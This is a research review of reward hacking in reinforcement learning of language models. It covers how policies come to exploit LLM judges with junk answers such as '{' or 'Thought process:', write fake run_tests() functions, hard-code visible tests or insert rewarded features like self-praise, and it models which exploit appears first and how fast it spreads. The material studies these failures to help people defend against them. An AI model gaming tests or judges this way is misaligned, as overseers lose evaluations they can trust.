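The low-entropy models were the most accurate at both sizes. The high-entropy model scored slightly higher on pass@64 at the larger size, so its variety may have had some value. But high-entropy pretraining caused entropy to collapse rapidly early in reinforcement learning, which removed much of the extra variety.

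Another version of the loss penalized only tokens outside the model's 100 most likely predictions. It did about as well as the low-entropy version, with accuracies of 16.5% and 36.0%. This suggests how to reconcile the results with those of Aphale and Liu. Pretraining on 500 billion tokens and repeated fine-tuning on 5,000 problems both lower entropy, but pretraining can remove implausible continuations while keeping many good ones, whereas the fine-tuning may remove good ones too. If that is right, precise pretraining might make junk exploits such as a lone "{" rarer but would have less effect on a plausible-looking fake test.

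### The opening of a response

In the puzzle Countdown, the player must reach a target using each of three or four given numbers exactly once. Because a program can list every solution, researchers can see which ones a policy has stopped finding. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (Zhou and Li, 2026) groups solutions by their first number and operation. With the numbers 4, 5, 7 and 9 and a target of 24, for example, some solutions begin with "4 ×" and others with "5 −".

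They trained Qwen2.5-3B with PPO, an older, related algorithm that uses a learned estimate of expected reward where GRPO uses the group average. At each checkpoint, they sampled 320 responses to each of 150 problems and measured coverage, the share of all valid solutions that appeared in the responses.

| Checkpoint | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.001 | 0.228 | 0.097 |
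| Step 50 | 0.051 | 0.596 | 0.337 |
| Step 150 | 0.323 | 0.457 | 0.152 |
| Step 275 | 0.285 | 0.385 | 0.111 |

Fewer than 3% of the base model's responses had the required format, so at least part of the early rise in coverage came from learning the format. From step 50 to step 275, pass@1 rose more than fivefold while coverage fell by two-thirds. Coverage also halved on the 58 problems that the policy solved at both steps, so failure on harder problems explains only part of the loss. The pattern was similar in a public series of GRPO checkpoints, where coverage fell from 0.467 to 0.268.

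Zhou and Li compared the probabilities of 1,530 valid solutions at steps 25 and 275 to find where in a response the change occurred. Training lowered the log-probability of tokens up to the first operation by an average of 4.50 nats per token, making each token about 90 times less likely. In the rest of the solution, log-probability fell by 0.28 nats per token, making each token about a quarter less likely.

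The policy could still complete many of the solutions it no longer started. Zhou and Li identified 28 openings that appeared at step 50 but never in the 320 samples per problem at step 275. When they supplied one of these openings, the policy at step 275 reached a valid solution 53% of the time, compared with 48% at step 50. The exact rates are uncertain with only 28 openings, but a policy that had lost the ability altogether would have scored close to zero.

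In Countdown, only six to ten tokens of calculation remain after the opening. Math solutions are longer, which leaves more room for later errors, but Zhou and Li found a similar pattern in them. Reinforcement learning reduced the entropy of the first calculation by 30% in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and by 41% in a 14-billion-parameter one. When they gave a trained policy first calculations that it had stopped using, it reached a correct answer 85% of the time on grade-school problems and 71% on harder ones. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that the most likely first token becomes even more likely during training, although the choice of first token has little to do with correctness.

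If exploits follow the same pattern, where they begin in a response affects whether the policy keeps sampling them. A policy might stop sampling an exploit that needs an unusual first step, such as deciding to rewrite the tests, but still be able to carry it out if a prompt supplied that step. A fake run_tests() at the end of a solution can follow almost any opening, so it need not become rarer as openings become less varied.

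### Sharpening or expansion

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can do more than sharpen the starting distribution. Sharpening means that pass@1 rises while pass@k at large k stays level or falls, and expansion means that both rise.

*The Invisible Leash* (2025) supports the sharpening view. In every model tested, from 1 to 14 billion parameters, reinforcement learning added some successes but lost more overall. Verma found the same trade-off in a small test on 30 math problems. Reinforcement learning raised a Qwen3 model's pass@1 by 2.1 percentage points and its pass@16 by about 4.8, but the base model solved more problems when both had 64 attempts per problem.

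Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, observed both patterns. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and saved checkpoints along the way. They then ran reinforcement learning on grade-school math problems from each checkpoint, both directly and after supervised fine-tuning on solutions to the same problems. Direct reinforcement learning raised both pass@1 and pass@32. Reinforcement learning after fine-tuning raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. They conclude that the earlier fine-tuning causes sharpening.

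From about 10 billion tokens of pretraining, however, both routes reached a similar pass@32. Fine-tuning had already produced most of the gain, so reinforcement learning had less to add. The evidence is also limited, because the study never went beyond 32 samples and its main results leave out some runs that started from early checkpoints and failed to improve.

Pass@32 can rise without any new solutions. If a policy solves a problem 1% of the time, its pass@32 is 28%. Raising the success rate to 10% lifts pass@32 to 97%, although the policy could already solve the problem. In Zhou and Li's PPO run, pass@256 rose from 0.228 in the base model to 0.596 at step 50, then fell to 0.385 at step 275. Comparing only the base model with step 275 would suggest expansion and miss the later decline. For 33 problems that the policy solved at step 50 but not at step 275, even 2,048 samples per problem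 produced no solution.

Despite their labels, the two sides agree that reinforcement learning can make a rare response common and make other responses too rare to find. For exploits, the first effect is the dangerous one, and it only requires a response that the policy could already produce.

Fine-tuning does not always lead to sharpening. In the Olmo 3 series, Zhou and Li measured a pass@64 of 0.781 after SFT, 0.784 after DPO and 0.828 after reinforcement learning. The entropy of the first calculation fell only from 1.269 nats after DPO to 1.137 after reinforcement learning. The variety of the fine-tuning data may matter more than whether a model was fine-tuned. When Zhou and Li fine-tuned a model on eight Countdown solutions per problem, coverage was 0.766, compared with 0.471 for one solution. Bansal and colleagues found that fine-tuning on about 23 solutions per problem gave a higher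 pass@8 and pass@32 than direct reinforcement learning.

### Keeping entropy up

GRPO's clipping rule is one cause of falling entropy. With the usual limit of 20%, a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2% in one update, while a token at 90% can rise to 100%. DAPO therefore raises the upper limit to 28%, a change called clip-higher. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that the upper limit reduces entropy and the lower limit increases it, even when rewards are random. Random rewards do not systematically covary with probability, so entropy can fall for reasons unrelated to which responses succeed.

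Cui and colleagues proposed two methods, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, that act on individual tokens. Both score each token by multiplying its log-probability by its advantage, after subtracting the batch average from each. A few tokens have extreme scores: at the first step of one run, the top 0.02% averaged 5.65, compared with 0.003 for all tokens. Clip-Cov picks a random 0.02% of tokens from those with scores between 1 and 5 and leaves them out of the update. KL-Cov applies a KL penalty to the highest-scoring 0.02% or 0.2%, depending on the model.

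| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6% | 45.8% |
| GRPO with clip-higher | 38.8% | 47.2% |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4% | 50.3% |
| KL-Cov | 40.6% | 52.2% |

The figures are average accuracies on seven math benchmarks. KL-Cov kept entropy more than ten times higher than ordinary GRPO did once entropy under GRPO had levelled off. These runs ended with more entropy and better accuracy, so the trade-off in the fitted law is not a fixed limit on reinforcement learning.

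Zhou and Li restored some variety after training by blending the last layers of the step-275 policy with the same layers from step 50. This raised coverage from 0.111 to 0.152 without lowering pass@1. Asking the policy for a different method raised coverage only to 0.125.

Neither group measured how its method affects exploits. Cui and colleagues chose tasks with checkable answers to avoid reward hacking, but the arithmetic of Clip-Cov suggests one possible effect. If the average log-probability of a token is −0.3, even a token with a probability of 100% in a response with an advantage of 2.47 would score only 0.74. To score above 1, a token generally has to be rare and belong to a response that did worse than average. Clip-Cov would therefore mostly keep rare choices in failed responses from becoming rarer. Some of those choices would be genuine attempts at a hard problem, and others could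 be exploits that the test happened to reject.

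## Which exploit is found first

When no rule can check an answer, developers often use another language model to judge whether it matches a reference answer. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run in which the policy stopped solving problems and wrote only openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, kept marking as correct. On one set of general questions, that judge accepted "Thought process:" 67% of the time, and GPT-4o accepted it 29% of the time.

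Knowing which wrong answers a judge accepts is not enough to predict which flaw a policy will exploit. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on math problems, with a small DeepSeek model as a backup judge for answers that a rule had rejected. In separate tests, the judge accepted bare symbols such as "{" 24% of the time, but the policy never exploited this weakness. They then fine-tuned the judge, which made it more accurate, but after about 450 training steps the policy began to fool it with "{" and long stretches of gibberish.

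Huang and colleagues suggest that their policies were too weak to exploit the original judge. Lyu and colleagues tested a different explanation, that the outcome depends on both how often the policy writes each junk answer and how often the judge accepts it.

### A worked example of exposure

Exposure is the expected number of rewarded exploits per training step:

exposure = responses per step × propensity × false-positive rate

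Take two junk answers to a math problem. One says that advanced algorithms have confirmed the answer, and the other says that certain theorems prove it. Neither gives an answer. In one of the starting policies that Lyu and colleagues prepared, the algorithm claim made up 2.13% of responses, and the judge accepted it on 61% of problems. With 256 responses per step, its exposure was

256 × 0.0213 × 0.61 = 3.3

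The policy exploited the algorithm claim first, at step 60, as exposure predicted. Someone who had tested only the judge would have expected the theorem claim to come first, because the judge accepted it on 90% of problems. But the theorem claim made up only 0.59% of responses, so its exposure was just 256 × 0.0059 × 0.90 = 1.4.

### Separating propensity from the judge's errors

If policies happened to favour the same junk that judges accept, nobody could tell which factor mattered. Lyu and colleagues therefore set the propensities themselves. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of them with junk from 14 families. They divided the families into three groups and rotated the doses across three seeds, an arrangement called a Latin square:

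| Group | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: five families, including the algorithm and theorem claims | 0.3% | 1.2% | 4.0% |
| B: five families, including "Thought process:" | 1.2% | 4.0% | 0.3% |
| C: four families, including "{" | 4.0% | 0.3% | 1.2% |

Each percentage is a family's share of the examples, so 4.0% means 80 examples. Every family receives every percentage once, while the judge's rating of the family stays the same. After fine-tuning, the researchers sampled each starting policy 4,000 times per problem set to measure the propensities.

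The experiments used seven judges. The four core judges were the two from Huang and colleagues' study, a small math model that was easy to fool, and xVerify, which accepted no junk string on more than 0.4% of problems. The other three served only to test whether the findings carried over. The experiments also used two sets of problems: hard ones, which the original model had solved once or twice in eight attempts, and easy ones, which it had solved five to seven times.

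The main experiment had 36 GRPO runs of 300 steps:

- 24 runs combined each core judge with both sets of problems and all three seeds.
- 9 runs used the three additional judges on hard problems.
- 3 runs started from a policy fine-tuned without any junk.

Ten more runs tested predictions that the researchers had recorded before training. Six started from policies seeded with only two exploits, and four repeated earlier runs with one exploit blocked.

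### Exposure against its two factors

The policy learned to exploit its judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. The table shows how often the first exploit to rise had the highest exposure, the highest false-positive rate or the highest propensity.

| Score | Main runs with exploitation (12) | Two-exploit runs (6) | Runs with one exploit blocked (4) | AUROC, core runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 | 6 | 3 | 0.974 |
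| False-positive rate | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0.937 |
| Propensity | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0.847 |

AUROC is the chance that an exploit that took off has a higher score than one that did not, where 0.5 is guessing. The false-positive rate does well on this measure partly because the judge rejects many exploit strings every time, which rules them out whatever their propensity. Predicting which of the possible exploits comes first is harder, and the false-positive rate was right only half the time. The judge's ordinary accuracy predicted risk worse than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.379.

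In 5 of the 12 runs, the exploit found first had the highest exposure (the product of propensity and false-positive rate) but was not the highest on either factor alone. The data do not show that the two factors should be weighted exactly equally, because a range of other weightings also ranks the first-found exploit highest in every run. The 12 runs are also not fully independent, since they share three starting policies. Counting by starting policy and including the two-exploit runs, exposure correctly identified the first exploit for all nine policies, propensity for four and the false-positive rate for two.

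Exposure also explains why the more accurate of the two judges was exploited more often. The fine-tuned judge was correct on 97.9% of the policy's ordinary answers, compared with 93.3% for the original. But it accepted "{" on 63% of problems and "Thought process:" on 61%, while the original accepted them on 13% and 37%. When the same three starting policies were trained on hard problems, all three exploited the fine-tuned judge and one exploited the original.

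The runs with two exploits are a cleaner test, because junk made up only 3.0% or 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples, compared with about a quarter in the main runs. The researchers chose each pair so that exposure would disagree with one of its factors. They ran each pair twice, and these are the first runs:

| Exploit | Propensity | False-positive rate | Exposure | Onset (step) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
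| Algorithm claim | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | 60 |
| Theorem claim | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | none |
| | | | | |
| "{" | 2.46% | 69% | 4.33 | 40 |
| "Thought process:" | 0.66% | 86% | 1.46 | 50 |
| | | | | |
| Theorem claim | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | 60 |
| Fake system notice | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | none |

In the first two pairs, the more common exploit came first even though the judge accepted it less often. In the last pair, the theorem claim came first despite its lower propensity, because the judge accepted it three times as often as the fake system notice. The same exploits came first in the second runs. The leading exploit had 2.3 to 3.8 times the exposure of the other, so none of these pairs was close. The researchers discarded four starting policies from another pair because sampling error could have reversed the prediction.

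### Blocking one exploit

A developer who knows about a flaw might reject answers that use it. Lyu and colleagues simulated this by repeating four hard-problem runs with one exploit rejected by rule, which they call masking. In two runs they masked the exploit with the highest false-positive rate, and the same exploit came first as in the original run. In the other two they masked the exploit that had originally come first, and a different one took its place after a delay of only 10 or 20 steps.

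Exposure predicted the first exploit in three of these runs. In the fourth, the fake system notice had the highest exposure, but the algorithm claim, ranked third, came first. The judge accepted 30% of answers with the fake notice and 26% of all the starting policy's answers, so the notice earned barely more than an average answer. Exposure includes all the reward an exploit receives and doesn't subtract what the policy would have received without it.

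### From exposure to onset

An exploit with twice the exposure collects rewards twice as fast, so if it needs a roughly fixed number of rewards to take off, it should do so in half the time. The 12 first exploits in the main runs fit this well:

onset step ≈ 281 / exposure^1.03

This puts onset at about step 138 for an exposure of 2 and about step 69 for an exposure of 4. The exploits that took off had earned between 234 and 804 rewards before onset. Because this number is only roughly constant, the researchers recorded a wide range around each prediction. For the algorithm claim in the table, they predicted onset at step 82, with a range of 44 to 153.

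Onset fell within the range in all nine masked or two-exploit runs where Deng and colleagues had also predicted the right exploit. In the two-exploit runs, onset came early, at 62–73% of the predicted step, because the exploits spread faster than those in the main runs. The formula also applies to only one training recipe, and they needed a simulation to predict onset across different problem orders, group sizes and learning rates.

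### Why only hard problems led to exploitation

All the exploitation in the main runs occurred on hard problems. On easy ones, exploits with exposures as high as 9.4 did not become common, although the judges accepted junk equally often on both sets. Twelve pairs of core runs differed only in problem difficulty. In seven of these pairs, the policy exploited the judge only on the hard problems, and no pair showed the reverse.

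The explanation lies in the advantage that GRPO gives a passing response, which in a group of eight with a pass rate of q is

√(7(1 − q)/(8q))

Early in training, the judges that could be fooled accepted about 20% of responses to hard problems (q = 0.2) and 65% of responses to easy ones (q = 0.65). An accepted response has an advantage of 1.87 on a hard problem and 0.69 on an easy one, so an accepted exploit is reinforced about 2.7 times as strongly on a hard problem. If the advantage were not divided by the standard deviation, this ratio would be a little over two.

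Rejected exploits matter too, because they push the policy away from the exploit. Averaged over both outcomes, an exploit's advantage is proportional to

(false-positive rate − q) / √(q(1 − q))

The algorithm claim is accepted 61% of the time. Its average advantage is +0.96 at q = 0.2 but −0.08 on the easy problems, where q = 0.65, so training on those would make the claim slightly rarer. An exploit with high exposure can therefore still decline when ordinary answers earn more reward.

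Multiplying this expression by propensity gives the initial growth rate that the replicator equation predicts for GRPO. Lyu and colleagues tried this rate as an alternative score, using the judge's acceptance rate for the starting policy as q. Its AUROC on the core runs was 0.993, which was higher than exposure's, mostly because of the easy problems. It ranked the same exploits first as exposure did in the main and two-exploit runs, and it also missed one of the four masked runs.

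A correct answer nearly always passes, so in the idealized replicator equation, correct answers should outgrow an exploit that passes 61% of the time. They did not, probably because the policy can learn to write the same sentence on every problem but cannot reliably produce correct answers. Its alternative is to attempt the problem, which earns an average reward of about 0.2 on hard problems and 0.65 on easy ones. If so, the algorithm claim earns more than an honest attempt on hard problems and about the same on easy ones.

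If this is right, easy problems should offer less protection against an exploit that always passes. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on programming exercises where it could write its own run_tests(). They counted a run as hacking once exploits outnumbered correct responses (or, in rare cases, once the model's answers had degenerated). All ten runs hacked on exercises that the model initially solved 20% of the time. Mixing in easier exercises raised initial success to 49%, but six in ten runs still hacked, starting about 70 steps later on average. Extending the easier runs from 400 to 800 steps made little difference, so the remaining runs were not just slower to start hacking.

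A fake run_tests() that passes every time has a positive average advantage on any exercise that the policy sometimes fails. By the formula above, that advantage is about half as large at a 49% pass rate as at 20%. Difficulty therefore affected the odds of hacking in this environment but did not strictly determine whether it could occur. In Lyu and colleagues' experiment, the easy and hard problems also came from different mixtures of sources, which might explain part of the difference in results.

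### When a better-paid exploit takes over

The first exploit to spread did not always last. In the two-exploit runs, "Thought process:" replaced "{" both times; its onset came 10 steps later in one run and 130 steps later in the other. The theorem claim also replaced the algorithm claim in one of their two runs. Before training, these later exploits had exposures of only 0.89 to 1.46, so ranking exploits by exposure would not have put them first.

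The rarer exploits had a higher false-positive rate. Early in training, the judge accepted about a fifth of all responses, so both exploits in a pair earned more than the average reward. The more common one was rewarded more often and spread first. As it filled the groups, the average reward rose towards its acceptance rate. Once nearly every response made the algorithm claim, the average would be about 0.61 and that claim would no longer earn more than average, while the theorem claim, at 0.90, would still earn 0.29 more.

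An exploit's starting frequency and its fitness, meaning the reward it earns, affect its spread differently. In the replicator equation, the ratio of a higher-reward exploit's frequency to a lower-reward one's grows exponentially at a rate equal to the difference between their rewards. The higher-reward exploit therefore eventually becomes more common, however rare it was at first, and starting frequency affects only how long that takes. With a finite number of samples, though, the higher-reward exploit can disappear before it has time to spread, just as genetic drift can eliminate a beneficial allele.

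The theorem claim took over from the algorithm claim in one run, where it started at 0.39% of responses. In the other run it started at 0.59%, but the policy stopped producing it and kept making the algorithm claim. A higher starting frequency would be expected to help the theorem claim, so chance during training seems a reasonable guess for why the runs differed, though two runs cannot show the cause.

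In six of Lyu and colleagues' runs, a second exploit spread later, and each time it had a higher false-positive rate than the first. Ranking exploits by exposure therefore helps auditors choose which flaw to fix first, but a rare exploit that the judge almost always accepts also deserves attention.

Deng and colleagues observed a related pattern in a different programming environment, where the prompt includes a few example tests and passing those is enough for full reward. Most of the early responses that passed only the examples were ordinary incorrect programs. Programs that hard-coded the expected outputs were much rarer but eventually dominated. Hard-coding works wherever the tests are visible, whereas an incorrect program that happens to pass on one exercise is of little use on the next. Deng and colleagues used their simulator to estimate how much rewarding a hack on one exercise increases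 hacking on others, an effect that counting exploits in the starting policy would not reveal. The exercises with the largest estimated effects produced hard-coding and similar shortcuts.

### Exploits that go with good answers

When a judge uses a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer, a response can be good and also contain a feature that the judge wrongly rewards. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built an environment called CHERRL to study this. One judge scores a response against the rubric, and another adds a bonus of 0.5 if the response contains a chosen feature. The researchers know the score without the bonus, so they can see when the score with the bonus begins to diverge from it.

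The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on instruction following and medical questions, rewarding one of four features in each run. The table gives the step at which they judged that the model began exploiting the reward. They required both a gap between the two scores and frequent use of the feature in high-scoring responses. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and used the most common result.

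| Task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Onset (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Blessings and warm closing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| Medical | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | Three-part format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Instructions | Blessings and warm closing phrases | not given | none |
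| Medical | Fixed format | not given | none |

The odds ratio compares how often a feature appeared in good and bad responses during the first 60 steps. A ratio of 1 means no association, and a ratio below 1 means the feature was more common in bad responses. Features with lower ratios generally took longer to spread, with a rank correlation of −0.83 across only six runs.

This is what Lande's equation would suggest. As the model learns to write better answers, features that accompany good answers become more common, and those that accompany bad answers become rarer. Self-praise had to spread despite the second effect. Exposure leaves out both effects because it counts only the rewards for the exploit itself.

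Starting frequency could explain some of the same results. Wang and colleagues suggest that two features never became established because the model rarely produced them in those settings. Self-praise may have developed slowly for the same reason, but the published odds ratios cannot separate the effect of rarity from that of association with poor answers. Varying rarity and this association independently, as Lyu and colleagues did with propensity and false-positive rate, would settle this.

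Larger bonuses also led to earlier onset, though the effect was proportionally smaller for the three-part format. For particular words in medical answers, onset came at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3, at 91 with 0.5 and at 70 with 1.0. For the format, it came at 316, 301 and 262. The format also spread slowly once the model had found it, taking about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30% of responses whatever the bonus. When asked directly for each feature, the untrained model produced the format correctly 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time. How soon a model finds an exploit and how fast the exploit then spreads can therefore have different causes.

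### Exploits that nobody planted

The evidence for exposure comes from one 1.5-billion-parameter policy, trained for 300 steps on math problems with whole-number answers. The researchers could calculate exposure only for the 14 exploit families they already knew about. A larger policy might find an exploit that no one has identified.

The most important limit is that they planted the exploits. When fine-tuned without junk, the policy produced only five responses from the 14 families among 76,800 in a run against the judge fine-tuned by Huang and colleagues. None of the three main runs without seeding led to exploitation either, which agrees with the original model's very low exposure (below 0.03). Extending the onset formula far beyond its data would put onset after more than 10,000 steps. But runs without exploitation cannot show whether exposure would correctly predict which exploit a policy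 finds unaided. The effect of seeding dose alone was also uncertain. Exploits took off in none of 112 cases at 0.3%, two at 1.2% and seven at 4.0%, a trend that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056).

Policies sometimes find such exploits without planted examples. Huang and colleagues' policy, which was a larger model trained for longer than Lyu and colleagues', arrived at "{" and gibberish, and Zhao and colleagues' policy arrived at "Thought process:". Neither study measured how often the starting policy produced these answers, so their results can't show whether exposure would have predicted the outcome. The two-exploit runs are closer to natural conditions than the main runs, with a contamination level nearer to the 1.2% that was enough for hacking in Khalifa and colleagues' experiment.

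Models' low natural tendency to hack rewards has hindered other experiments. The research group EleutherAI built about 750 programming problems with 26 types of exploit. Its *Investigating reward hacking* reports that Qwen models were very slow to learn to hack under reinforcement learning unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits.

Measuring such low propensities by ordinary sampling takes many samples. An alternative is importance sampling, in which the tester starts the model's response with text that makes the exploit more likely, then corrects the count for how unlikely that text was. In EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators*, this method underestimated exploit rates by orders of magnitude early in training, but the trend in the estimates separated the types of exploit that later emerged from those that did not, with a perfect AUROC. That test used fine-tuning instead of reinforcement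 learning, so the method has not yet been shown to predict which exploit a policy finds when it is trained on a reward.

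## How soon an exploit takes over

Exposure can indicate which exploit a policy will find first, but not how many training steps that will take. An exploit can spread only after the policy samples it and earns a reward for it. To take over, it then has to grow from a tiny share of responses to a large one.

### Waiting for the first reward

Suppose a policy produces an exploit with probability p, the test always accepts it, and training samples N responses per step. The chance that a step contains no exploit is (1 − p)^N, so the median wait for the first one is about

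ln 2 / (Np) steps

At 256 responses per step, this gives 27 steps for an exploit with a probability of 1 in 10,000 and about 2,700 steps for one with a probability of 1 in a million. In a 300-step run, the first would almost certainly appear, and the second would have a 7% chance of appearing. If the test accepted each exploit only half the time, the waits for a reward would double.

*Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) proves a similar result for a policy with only two possible responses, one of which earns a reward. GRPO does not change this policy until a group contains both responses, which takes at least 1/(bp) groups on average, where b is the group size.

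A real policy keeps changing before it first samples the exploit, because it learns from its other responses. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that a response the policy never samples gets no direct update and loses probability as others gain it, so the exploit may take longer to appear than the formula suggests. It may also appear sooner if training on honest responses makes it more likely, as when rewarding careful solutions leads a model to write more tests.

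### Two ways to grow

One reward is rarely enough for an exploit to take over, since exploits in the main runs of Lyu and colleagues began to increase rapidly only after hundreds of rewards. How long that takes depends on how much each reward changes the policy.

In the replicator equation, a rare exploit grows by the same percentage at every step as long as the average reward stays the same. Its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), then rise by a constant amount g per step, where p is its current probability. An exploit with starting probability p₀ therefore reaches half of all responses after ln((1 − p₀)/p₀)/g steps.

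Ordinary gradient ascent introduces an extra factor of the exploit's own probability, so it is more natural to assume that each rewarded exploit raises the log-odds by a fixed amount δ. A step contains about Np exploits, so growth is slow at first and speeds up as they become more common. The exploit then takes roughly 1/(δNp) steps to reach half of all responses.

The table compares the two models at 256 responses per step, with g = 0.1 and δ = 0.01. These values are only illustrative and were chosen so that the models give nearly the same result for an exploit that starts at 1%.

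| Starting probability | Median wait for first exploit | Growth at a constant rate | Growth with a fixed gain per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | under 1 step | 46 steps | 40 steps |
| 1 in 10,000 | 27 steps | 92 steps | 3,900 steps |
| 1 in 1 million | 2,700 steps | 138 steps | 390,000 steps |

If an exploit grows at a constant exponential rate, making it 100 times rarer only doubles its growth time, from 46 steps to 92. If the gain per reward is fixed, the same change multiplies the growth time by about 100. Rarity would therefore be a much stronger protection under the second model.

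The second model fits the results of Lyu and colleagues somewhat better. It implies that onset time is inversely proportional to exposure, as they found, and that the number of rewards needed changes only slowly with the starting rate. They also calculated a growth time based on the logarithm of propensity, as in the first model. Its rank correlation with onset time was 0.73, compared with −0.84 for exposure, which is a small difference in strength given only 14 onsets.

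### A word as the exploit

A simpler experiment covers a wider range of starting rates. In Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), Jessica Li trained the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 to write a story about an ancient forest and rewarded it for using a particular word that the prompt did not mention. Each run rewarded a different word and lasted 100 steps.

| Rewarded word | Responses with the word before training | Steps until half contained it |
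|---|---|---|
| whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 |

"Tuesday" had reached 47.7% when the run ended. According to the post, each doubling of the starting rate saves three to five steps when the rate is above 1%, and the relationship flattens below that. Judging by the figures, though, it seems mostly to steepen, as each halving of the rate adds about 3 steps between "forgotten" and "midnight" but about 15 between "midnight" and "ocean".

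An inverse relationship fits better. The formula 9 + 0.15/p gives 11, 19, 41, 57 and 105 steps for the five words from "forgotten" to "Tuesday", which is close for every word except "copper". One would expect this pattern if each reward had a fixed effect, but the starting rates are imprecise. All six percentages correspond to whole numbers of responses out of 640, so the rates for the three rarest words may come from one, two and three occurrences.

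The post attributes the delay at low rates to an early "search" phase. For "Tuesday", most of that delay must have come from slow growth after the word first appeared, because with a batch of 128 responses, a word that appears in 0.16% of responses has a median wait of only three or four steps before its first occurrence.

Prime Intellect concludes that no exploit is too rare to take off and that rare ones only take longer. However, the experiment tested nothing rarer than about 1 in 640. At the same batch size, a word with a frequency of 1 in a million would take a median of 5,400 steps to appear once. An exploit that slow would probably never matter in a run of a few hundred steps.

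### Competition from the task

How soon the exploit took over depended on more than its starting rate. In a second set of experiments, the model had to write a short text that followed up to nine rules, and the hidden word was "silver". The reward was a weighted average of the score for following the rules and a bonus for the word.

"Silver" reached half of responses after 38 steps when the model earned the task score only by following every rule at once, which it almost never did. This took 47 and 51 steps in two versions so easy that the model had full marks from the start, and 58 and 77 steps in versions where the model could improve gradually.

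The fast hacking on easy tasks seems to conflict with Lyu and colleagues, who saw exploitation only on hard problems. The difference probably comes from how the exploit earns its reward. In their experiments, an exploit could earn no more than a correct answer, so it had little advantage when correct answers were frequent. In the "silver" experiments, the bonus was added to the task score. Once every response earned full marks for the task, their rewards differed only by the bonus. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, even a tiny bonus would then give a lone response with "silver" a large advantage.

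Attempts to prevent the exploit sometimes made it spread sooner. Forbidding the letter "v" ruled out "silver" but also made the task harder, and hacking increased. Telling the model not to write about metals moved the takeoff from step 64 to step 41, and in a 3-billion-parameter model from step 66 to step 53. Prime Intellect suggests that mentioning metals made related words more likely, even though the instruction was to avoid them.

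*CATCH* (2026) is a testbed for reinforcement learning on coding tasks with deliberate loopholes. According to Lyu and colleagues' summary, a model's initial propensity to hack and the difficulty of earning reward both influence when hacking emerges.

### One loophole, many training recipes

Deng and colleagues provide the largest set of runs on this question, 325 in total. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 or 4 billion parameters, using 33 combinations of model, loophole and training settings, which they call recipes. The loophole was run_tests() in 305 runs and the visible example tests in the other 20. The training settings included exercise order, the number of responses per exercise, the learning rate and the strength of the KL penalty.

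A policy that hacked more often before training sometimes reached onset, the point at which half of sampled responses were hacks, much later than one that hacked less. Onset also varied widely with the order of the exercises, the learning rate and the number of responses, even when the starting policy was the same.

Some of this follows from the waiting-time formula. Sampling 64 responses per exercise instead of 16 raises the total per step from 256 to 1,024, which cuts the median wait for a 1-in-10,000 exploit from 27 steps to 7. The order of the exercises also matters if only a few of them produce hacks. Suppose only 10 of the 992 exercises ever do. At 16 exercises per step, a complete pass takes 62 steps, so if those ten come last, the policy cannot earn a reward for hacking before step 62.

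### How hacking spreads between exercises

Hacking takes over within a run because a reward on one exercise also changes what the model does on others. The average run with the larger model and the run_tests() loophole lasted 193 steps, so each exercise came up about three times. Three updates could hardly turn a rare hack into the usual answer if each update affected only the exercise it came from.

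Deng and colleagues built a simulator, SimHack, that includes this spread. For each exercise, it tracks the probabilities of a correct response, a hack and anything else. At each step it draws responses at random from these probabilities, calculates advantages as GRPO would, and updates every exercise, including those not in the batch. If Δ is the change in an exercise's log-odds since training began, measured relative to "anything else", then, leaving out a smoothing term, the update is

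new Δ = (1 + ηA)Δ + ηb

where η depends on the learning rate, and A and b depend on the sampled responses.

The additive part, b, raises or lowers the log-odds regardless of what has happened before. It sums the advantages of the sampled correct responses and hacks, each weighted by how strongly that response affects the exercise. If only the exercise's own responses contributed, this would be simple selection with a roughly fixed gain per reward. Contributions from other exercises also let hacking spread to this one. If hacks on other exercises raise an exercise's log-odds of hacking by 0.1 per step, a hack rate that starts at 1 in 10,000 will reach one half after 92 steps, even if the exercise has come up only once or twice and the policy has never sampled a hack on it.

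The multiplicative part, A, acts on the change that has already built up. When A is positive, hacking keeps growing on the exercises where it has already grown, and the growth accelerates. When A is negative, the accumulated change shrinks.

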